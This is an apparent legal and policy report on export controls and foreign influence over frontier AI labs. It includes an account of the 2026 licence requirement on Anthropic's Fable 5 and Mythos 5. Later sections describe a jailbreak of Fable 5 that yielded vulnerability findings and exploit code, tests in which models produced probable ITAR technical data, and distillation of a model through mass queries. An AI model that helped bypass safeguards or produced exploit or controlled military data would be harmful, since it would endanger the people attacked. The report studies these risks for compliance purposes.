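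Foreign customers can apply pressure just by threatening to leave. SpaceX gets about a fifth of its revenue from the US government, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026), and has warned investors that looking too close to the US military could discourage foreign governments from buying its services. A lab that sells to both the Pentagon and Gulf ministries could face the same conflict. No public figures show how much any of the three labs earns from Gulf governments.

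Gulf data centres are probably the strongest source of influence that does not involve shares. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the ruling family, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. That November, xAI and Humain announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia. In each case, the host state has power over the land, electricity and permits, and the lab has expensive commitments that it cannot easily move.

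The host government's leverage depends on the share of the lab's computing located in its country. If a Gulf site provided 5% of a lab's capacity and the government delayed the site's power supply, the lab could postpone some experiments. At 30%, the lab might have to turn away customers or delay a new model, and would have a strong reason to give the government what it wanted. These percentages are illustrative, because the labs do not publish how their computing is divided between countries.

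The United States also has leverage because the data centres need American chips, but it has been relaxing its controls for the Emirates. In July 2026, *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) reported that Washington would improve the country's export status. Eligible Emirati recipients can now obtain some American technology without applying for a licence each time, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Officials will therefore have fewer chances to attach conditions to individual shipments.

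DCSA has other tools for limiting foreign influence that does not come from ownership. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations suggests giving independent directors specific oversight duties, or forming an executive committee to oversee matters that affect classified contracts. A lab could require such a committee's approval for any plan that would make it more dependent on one host country. These measures would protect classified work but would not stop a government from using its data centre to bargain over a commercial product.

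### How much leverage Gulf capital brings

Companies that accept Gulf money can reasonably argue that passive stakes are routine. Sovereign funds own small shares of thousands of Western companies, and most of these funds want a good return. They cannot elect a director at Anthropic or SpaceX, and they share each funding round with many other investors. A cleared company can also formally exclude them from classified information. A rule against all such money would favour the labs with the richest American backers.

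Critics point out that a lab which expects to need more money has reasons to please its investors, whatever their voting rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the same concern in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wrote that the company would seek Gulf investment because the region had so much capital that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder. He admitted that the money would probably enrich authoritarian rulers, and warned that the implied promise of future investment could give Gulf investors some soft power over the company. Amodei said Anthropic should accept purely financial investments and refuse further demands.

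Amodei regarded data centres as a separate and greater danger, because they could give authoritarian governments direct control over powerful AI. Anthropic had previously been more selective. In 2024, CNBC reported that the company, citing national security, would not let Saudi investors buy the FTX shares. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's Series F two months after Wired published the memo.

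OpenAI, by contrast, presented Stargate UAE as a way to help a friendly government build its own AI capacity in coordination with the US government, and to spread AI built on democratic values. That argument has some force if the Emirates would otherwise buy Chinese technology, but it leaves open what OpenAI would do if the Emirati government later asked for something that conflicted with those values.

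Gulf investment is also more political than investment from an ordinary fund. The Emirates have promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and EconoTimes reports that their ambassador said the plan was ahead of its first-year targets but did not disclose them. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) noted that an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. The US government might therefore object if a lab offended Abu Dhabi, since it has its own reasons to want the investment to continue.

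The concern about future funding is weaker for Anthropic now than when Amodei wrote his memo. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026. Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion on hand before the listing. With that much cash, Anthropic can afford to refuse any one fund. But its total commitments are about $900 billion, so it may need large investors again if revenue falls short of expectations.

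There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has made a frontier lab change a model or a policy. But such pressure would rarely leave a public trace, particularly if the lab gave way before being asked. On balance, the passive-stake argument is convincing for access to classified information, where votes, board seats and information rights matter most. It is much less convincing for a lab that relies on Gulf data centres, a concern that applies more to OpenAI and xAI than to Anthropic. Such a lab could make its position more credible by publishing the share of its computing in each host country and keeping each share small enough that it could operate without it.

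### CFIUS and the planned fast track

CFIUS has not publicly blocked or restricted any of the Gulf stakes in these three labs. It may have examined them without the public knowing, because its reviews are confidential by law. Purely passive stakes of 10% or less generally fall outside its takeover reviews.

CFIUS has intervened in Gulf investments in AI chip companies. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a start-up that Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed. CFIUS also reviewed G42's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which delayed the chipmaker's stock market listing. The parties converted G42's shares to non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. The Cerebras case is the more useful precedent for a lab negotiating with a Gulf fund, because it suggests that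 giving up voting rights can save a deal.

The Treasury plans to speed up reviews for frequent foreign investors by vetting them in advance, so that it does not have to ask them for the same information each time. A US official expected the programme to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority invest often enough to benefit, although the Treasury has not said that either will qualify. The programme would not shorten DCSA's separate review of a cleared lab.

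Foreign investment in American data centres can also lead to a CFIUS review, especially if the centres contain advanced computing technology or large amounts of sensitive data. PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that national-security rules now affect how developers finance these projects and choose their suppliers. A Gulf fund with only a passive stake in a lab could therefore still face a review when it invests in the lab's data centres.

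## Deciding which models, weights and outputs are export-controlled

Even a lab with no foreign investors or classified work has to decide for itself which of its files and services export law covers, and it is liable if it decides wrongly. In doubtful cases, it can ask the State Department to rule on whether an item belongs under the ITAR or the EAR, and it can ask BIS to classify an item on BIS's own list. But officials wrote most of these rules with blueprints, machine parts and ordinary software in mind, and some of the questions that matter most to an AI lab are still open.

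### Four questions in order

A lab can classify almost anything it holds by working through four questions.

1. Has someone published the item, or does it come from fundamental research that the lab means to publish? If so, it is usually outside the rules.
2. If not, is it a defence article or technical data on the US Munitions List, the ITAR's catalogue of weapons and military equipment?
3. If not, does an entry on BIS's Commerce Control List, a rule about end uses, or a notice to this one company require a licence?
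4. Who will receive it, where are they, and what is their nationality?

A lab needs to check the Munitions List before the Commerce list because the ITAR take priority. A lab that stops at a matching Commerce entry may miss that the item is a defence article.

The EAR and the ITAR define published information differently. Under the EAR, information is published if the public can get it and is free to pass it on, so a post on a lab's website qualifies. The ITAR list particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research. Khawam and Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute explain in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that information can therefore meet the EAR definition but not the ITAR one. Selling access to a model does not publish it, since customers never receive the weights.

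Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national-security reasons. Under the EAR, a company's research can qualify, but only the part it intends to publish. The ITAR definition covers only research at universities and similar institutions. Training methods that a lab keeps secret to stay ahead of competitors do not qualify, so labs that publish less have more material that could be export-controlled.

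The third question usually takes the most work. Each entry on the Commerce list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and most entries define items by technical specifications. SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* describes this approach as common to export control lists generally. An item subject to the EAR that matches no entry is "EAR99". A company can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations, or for forbidden end uses such as missile programmes. BIS can also require a licence for specified exports, including exports of unlisted items, by sending an individual company an is-informed letter rather than issuing a general rule.

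Export controls can treat the same transfer differently depending on the recipient's nationality and location. In Khawam and Schnabel's example, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the same transfer to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden.

### Model weights

No entry on the Commerce list covers model weights as such. There was one until November 2026, although BIS never enforced it.

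BIS announced that entry, ECCN 4E091, on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, as part of a larger rule on AI chips called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) summarises the rule. The entry applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take a little over three months to perform that many. Exporting such weights would have required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for companies from the United States and some close allies.

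Under the rule, 4E091 did not apply to model weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, however much computing had gone into training. The rule also excluded deemed exports, so a lab could have let an Indian researcher on a work visa handle controlled weights in San Francisco without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same weights to an Indian company's data centre in Bangalore. The drafters seem to have worried more about copies leaving the country than about who worked with the weights inside it.

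Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, BIS told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The withdrawal also removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Compliance guides based on measuring labs' training runs against 10^26 operations are out of date.

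An ordinary closed model's weights are probably EAR99, unless the lab built or tuned the model for something that another entry covers. Published weights are not subject to the EAR.

The legal category of weights is less clear. The EAR treat the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, but not the release of object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run. BIS classified weights as technology under 4E091. Now that the entry is gone, a lab could argue that weights resemble object code, because a computer runs them and nobody can read them. If that is right, letting a foreign employee copy the weights is not a deemed export. A cautious lab would not rely on that argument, given BIS's earlier classification.

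Whether weights meet the definition of technology is also disputed. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". A frontier model can help with thousands of items without being required for any of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises this problem about the June 2026 notice to Anthropic, which did not identify the items for which the company's models were supposedly necessary.

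Export rules make it easier to store weights abroad than to run them there. Under both the EAR and the ITAR, sending or storing unclassified data abroad is not an export if the data stay encrypted from end to end, the encryption meets a set standard and the company avoids certain countries. A lab can use this rule to keep backups abroad. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a lab that runs its model in an Abu Dhabi data centre has exported the weights to the Emirates. This normally needs no licence while the weights remain EAR99, but BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter, even after the lab has built the site.

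### Training code and data

The status of source code is clearer, because the deemed-export rule explicitly covers it. However, most training code is not on the Commerce list, because no entry describes a general program for training language models. Code that a lab has put on a public repository is outside the EAR, but the lab's private version, with its own improvements, is not exempt merely because it began as open-source software.

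Chip work is the main exception in a lab's ordinary business. The Commerce list covers advanced AI chips and the technology for developing and producing them, so a lab that designs its own processors almost certainly holds listed technology. It should classify the chip team's files separately from everything else.

Training data can be a bigger risk than code. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset may be ITAR technical data if it reflects the performance of weapons on the Munitions List, encodes targeting parameters or includes results from simulations of controlled missions. The format doesn't matter, so a spreadsheet of controlled radar test results remains controlled when someone converts it into training examples. A debugging session or a video call can release the same information to a foreign person.

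The export-control status of a model trained on such data is unsettled. The case for treating its weights as technical data is strong if the tuned model can reproduce a controlled specification, and much weaker if the data only made it slightly better at reading sensor logs. No test defines where the line falls. Caution is sensible because the ITAR have no general minimum threshold for controlled content. Under the EAR, a foreign product can often contain a small share of controlled US content without becoming subject to the rules, whereas an ITAR component usually stays controlled when it is built into a larger product. A lab that mixes a little ITAR data into its main training run could therefore face an argument that the whole model is a defence article, which it can avoid by using the data only to tune a separate copy.

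### Remote access to a model

Most foreign users send prompts to a server and get answers back, without ever receiving the model. For many years BIS held that this remote use did not count as exporting the software on the server, and it explained why in three advisory opinions, which are letters replying to particular inquirers.

BIS (2009) found that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality either. But if a provider sent customers controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, that would be an export. BIS also pointed to a separate rule that applies even when nothing is exported. Without a licence, US persons may not provide a service that they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical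 or biological weapons anywhere.

In the 2011 opinion, BIS found that a provider's foreign-national staff do not receive a deemed export of customers' content merely by maintaining the servers, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. Access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. The opinion therefore gives an AI lab little reassurance, because the lab's engineers can often reach its own code and weights as well as customers' files.

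BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to finished applications that people use in the cloud without downloading. Even a foreign government could use certain restricted encryption software this way, because the software stayed on its American server. But the letter added that "there may be export of technology in this context", a qualification that has become important for AI because it means a program's output might be controlled.

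On this reading, a user in Berlin who queries a model in Virginia does not receive an export of the model or its weights. That was the accepted position until June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for Anthropic's models on the novel theory that access to a model is itself an export. The three opinions were still on BIS's website at the end of that month, according to Mayer Brown. The opinions remain useful evidence of how BIS has read its own rules, but each applies only to the facts in the inquiry, and none of the inquirers described anything like a frontier model.

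The November 2026 rule narrowed the same loophole for rented computing. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to firms headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

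BIS did this by controlling where the chips go, without declaring remote access an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule is not aimed at customers asking a chatbot questions, but a lab that runs its model in a Gulf data centre and sells answers in bulk to a Chinese-owned company should ask its lawyers whether it is providing computing "to or for" that company.

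Congress may give BIS direct power over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a companion bill was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July and might also pass as part of the 2027 defence authorisation act. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate.

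The definition in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers any foreign person who uses a network to reach a controlled item from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk. Read literally, it could include a French employee in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Virginia. One supporter described the House text more narrowly, telling members that it concerned foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

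The Senate version appears narrower. Its sponsors described it as covering access "through cloud infrastructure" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes it for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. This wording could determine whether the law covers people who use models or only people who rent chips. Either version would leave BIS to write the controls.

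Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS lacks the power to regulate remote access under existing law, because Congress would otherwise have little need to grant it. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

### A model's answers

A model's answers can cross a border even if nobody exports the model. Khawam and Schnabel argue that some of these answers are export-controlled. The ITAR define technical data by what the information is for, such as designing, making, operating or repairing a defence article, and the EAR define technology in a similar way. Neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine produced the information.

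Suppose a user in Paris asks an American model three questions about tanks. He first asks how tank suspensions work in general, which is textbook engineering that the ITAR do not control. He then asks for a passage from an old repair manual, which is in the public domain and available from any public library. Finally, he asks how to repair a particular fault in the suspension of a current American tank. No published source explains the repair, but the model works out a correct procedure by combining scattered facts. Because the procedure is information for repairing a defence article, it is plausibly technical data, and sending it to France would need State Department approval. Giving the same answer to an American in Ohio would not be an export.

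Khawam and Schnabel argue that training a model on public text does not necessarily exempt its outputs from export controls. They say that a model can produce information that none of its sources contained, and that its training data may not all meet the legal tests for publication. They add that an answer to one user is not published just because anyone could have asked for it. Their point about new information is the most persuasive. It is less obvious that gathering published facts into one answer makes them controlled, since anyone is still free to share each fact.

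A test by the Law Reform Institute suggests that AI models already produce export-controlled technical data. Working with an expert who had made ITAR classifications, the institute questioned models from four leading American developers about several categories of the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. But nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. A confident but useless answer might not be technical data at all, so the test shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

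Deciding who is responsible for an export is harder. Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is normally the lab, at least when it both develops and serves a closed model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability under export law is strict, so the lab would not automatically escape liability because a user tricked the model.

BIS's 2009 opinion gives labs their best argument that they are not the exporter. BIS said that when a foreign customer exports data produced on rented computers, the customer gets the primary benefit and the provider is not the exporter. A lab could argue the same about the user in Paris, because he chose the question and wanted the procedure, and the lab did not know he had asked.

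This objection is serious but has two weaknesses. First, the customers in 2009 ran their own data through preset programs, and the provider could not see what they were running. An AI lab supplies the model that creates the information, trains it to refuse some requests and can usually monitor its use. Second, the opinion came from BIS, so it doesn't bind the State Department, which decides what the ITAR require. Some outputs are very probably controlled, but it is much less certain that a lab is liable for each one.

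A lab cannot realistically check every answer its models give. An expert may need hours to classify a single piece of technical information, and a model cannot reliably tell who is asking or where they are. Refusing every question near a controlled subject would block much ordinary engineering work. It is more sensible for a lab to concentrate on a few dangerous fields, test its models there with export specialists, and keep records of what it did. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to set priorities in much the same way.

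The same problem exists inside the lab, where staff often use models before release. These models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards, and an answer that gives a foreign employee controlled information could be a deemed export. This is one reason for a lab to have a technology control plan even if no mitigation agreement requires one.

### Work for a military customer

Under the ITAR, help can be a defence service only if it is given to a foreign person, so work for the US military is not in itself a defence service. It can become one if an allied officer joins the test sessions or a foreign subcontractor gets help connecting the model to a weapon. Training foreign forces also counts. Hinckley Allen (2023), a law firm, gives the example of teaching a foreign person to use AI to develop a lethal autonomous weapon.

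A lab that wants to sell to allied militaries needs to look at what its engineers will do. Setting up a general chatbot for a defence ministry's payroll office is not help with a defence article, but adapting a model to help mechanics maintain fighter aircraft probably is, even if the model is an ordinary commercial one. The lab would then need the State Department's approval, usually through a technical assistance agreement. It may need approval even if its engineers explain only public-domain information, because the State Department has long held that such assistance can still be a defence service.

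Whether a model can perform a defence service by itself is untested. If a chatbot helps a foreign soldier repair a missile launcher, the lab has arguably provided assistance, even though none of its employees took part. Labs would object that "furnishing assistance" implies that somebody knew whom they were helping.

Classified or military work can also turn the product into a defence article. The Munitions List includes developmental electronic systems funded by the Defense Department, except those that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military use. Hinckley Allen's claim that the list covers the results of any AI research the Department funds for military purposes is therefore too broad. A lab should try to get language identifying both uses into its contract before work begins. Otherwise it may have to argue about the status of its improvements afterwards.

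Certain intelligence-analytics software is on the Munitions List, and in August 2026 the State Department (2026) extended a temporary amendment to the list so that exporters would not think this software had been removed. A commercial model is unlikely to be covered just because it summarises reports well, but a version designed to analyse intercepted signals could be.

### How the ITAR and EAR differ

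A mistake over which set of rules applies can be expensive, because the ITAR are stricter on nearly every point.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State Department | BIS, in the Commerce Department |
| Nationality | Every citizenship a person holds or has held, and any current permanent residence | Most recent citizenship or permanent residence |
| Licences | Needed for nearly every foreign recipient, with limited exemptions; policy of refusal for China | Depend on the item, country, user and use; many exports need none |
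| Registration | Makers and exporters of defence articles must register, even if a maker exports nothing | None |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | About $1.27 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Maximum criminal penalty per violation | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |

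Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. Either agency can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a lab with customers around the world far more than a fine.

Nationality can be hard to establish even under the simpler EAR test. Under archived BIS guidance, an employer who is uncertain of a person's most recent citizenship or residency should request an opinion from BIS, which then looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. A lab that asks new staff only for their current passport has enough information for most EAR decisions but not for ITAR work.

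The difference in licensing matters most when a lab moves from commercial to military work. An EAR99 model can go to a British colleague, a Japanese customer and a Brazilian data centre without a licence. If the lab tunes a copy into a defence article, it needs an ITAR approval or exemption for each of those transfers, and it may have to register with the State Department even if it doesn't export the model.

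## The June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off within hours. The requirement was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

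That Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The requirement covered foreign persons in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

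Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. The company called the order disproportionate but complied by disabling both models for every customer. Its older models stayed online.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not change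 the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. His third letter, which Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW described, cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He kept the power to reimpose the controls.

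| Period in 2026 | Special licence requirement | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | None | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12–26 June | Both models, for any foreign person or destination | None |
| 26–30 June | Fable 5 as before; Mythos 5 except for listed organisations and Anthropic's staff | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them (Mythos 5) |
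| From 30 June | None | The public from 1 July (Fable 5); approved US organisations, with others to follow (Mythos 5) |

Anthropic ended the shutdown by negotiating until Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, so it did not need to obtain a licence. It also changed its product during the negotiations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research.

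### The government's reasons

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

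The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to withdraw Fable 5 before the letter arrived.

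More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. Their opinion matters because they would be among the first to deal with the attacks if the government were right, although many of them probably also wanted to use the models.

Semafor reported a separate concern, that Mythos had gone to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. This is a more natural reason for an export control than a jailbreak is, because an American criminal could do just as much harm with a jailbreak, and a ban on foreign users would not stop them.

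Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He neither confirmed nor denied that the call had taken place (S&P Global, 2026).

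This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have changed its mind after 12 June, or it may have been more worried about the model's abilities than about its safeguards. The Commerce Department has not published an assessment that would settle the question. The public evidence indicates that the bypass was real, but it does not establish that the bypass justified a worldwide ban.

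Kessler also testified that an is-informed letter does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The Commerce Department can therefore impose a licence requirement alone, but the other three departments also review a company's application for a licence.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. The fact that Anthropic received an order instead of a request is less suspicious if Sacks is right that it had already refused a request.

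### The two legal grounds

The letter relied on a statute and a regulation, and lawyers found the use of each one novel.

The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Cyber Security News reports that Commerce had never used the provision against a commercially available AI model. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

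There is also a dispute about procedure. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the next part of the same statute and, if not, on what basis he could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler's testimony does not fully answer them, because he was describing the regulation's procedure for is-informed letters, while the members were asking how the models had become a controlled technology.

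The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching "military-intelligence" users or uses. The rule covers named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. An is-informed letter under this rule might have stopped Anthropic from selling to a cloud reseller suspected of working for Chinese military intelligence, but the letter Anthropic received required a licence even for a hospital in Manchester. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly, but for sales of chips and chip equipment to specific customers in China.

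Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use, but objects to the scope, since nobody had used this rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Commerce's best defence is probably that a ban limited to the named countries could be evaded, because anyone can reach an online model through a borrowed account or a front company in a friendly country. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify the blanket ban as a precaution of this kind, which would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

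Both grounds also assume that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The quoted parts of the 12 June letter refer to exporting and transferring the models, not to answering prompts, so an aggressive lawyer might have argued that they covered only copies of the weights. That reading is hard to defend after the second letter, in which Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now in place for trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5.

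BIS's past statements suggest that access to a model is not an export. Besides its opinions on cloud computing, BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not the same as receiving it, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code too, and releasing object code is still not a deemed export.

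The comparison works well for an ordinary user who sends a few hundred prompts. It is less convincing for a foreign lab that sends millions to build a rival model, because that lab does gain something valuable. Even so, distillation would justify limiting suspicious bulk use, not banning every foreign person.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Fable 5 might have escaped control as widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful, since the public could use the model but could not get a copy of it.

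### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain what it lost to competitors during the suspension.

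Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. It mainly argues that the order went beyond what Congress has authorised. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint says no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. Legion also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects from some government restrictions. That argument is weaker on its face, because the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption.

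A customer suing the government has to show that the government caused its loss, but Anthropic itself switched off the models. Legion LegalTech argues in its complaint that Anthropic acted only under threat of enforcement. Legion also relies on a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

There is no public report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) as of early December 2026. The government could argue that the case became moot when Lutnick lifted the controls, and Legion could reply that he expressly kept the power to reimpose them. Without a judgment, no court has decided whether access to a model is an export, and the Commerce Department could rely on the same theory again.

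### Separating users by nationality

Anthropic said it shut the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". To comply while keeping the models online, it would have had to know both where each user was and whether they were a US person. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because some users in the United States, such as a French student in Boston, are foreign persons. The letter also covered exports to any destination, so serving an American in Paris was a problem as well.

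It is even harder to identify the people behind a business account. A bank may connect a model to its internal software, where hundreds of employees use it without logging in to Anthropic's site. Some requests come from automated agents working for someone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies to check indirect routes, including managed services and fallback settings that could send requests to a restricted model. Anthropic also sold access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, which have their own customers.

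A lab could prepare for a narrower shutdown, starting with its own staff. It already knows who they are, so it can link each employee's status under export law to their access to weights, code repositories and internal versions of the model. It could then cut off foreign employees' access to one model within minutes while the rest keep theirs. However, this would lock out some of the researchers best able to fix the fault, a problem Rozenshtein raised about the June order.

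The lab could offer business customers a separate service restricted to US persons in the United States. Each customer would verify its own users, keep records and promise not to pass requests on to anyone else. The lab would need to be able to switch off every other route to the model, including the cloud platforms, without interrupting this service. It could test the arrangement with a few large customers before having to rely on it.

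Consumers are the hardest group to verify. A passport check would identify most citizens, but permanent residents and protected refugees would need to show other documents. Few people would submit documents to use a chatbot, and the lab would hold a large, sensitive collection of immigration records. Even a well-prepared lab would probably have to close a consumer product temporarily and move its users to an older model.

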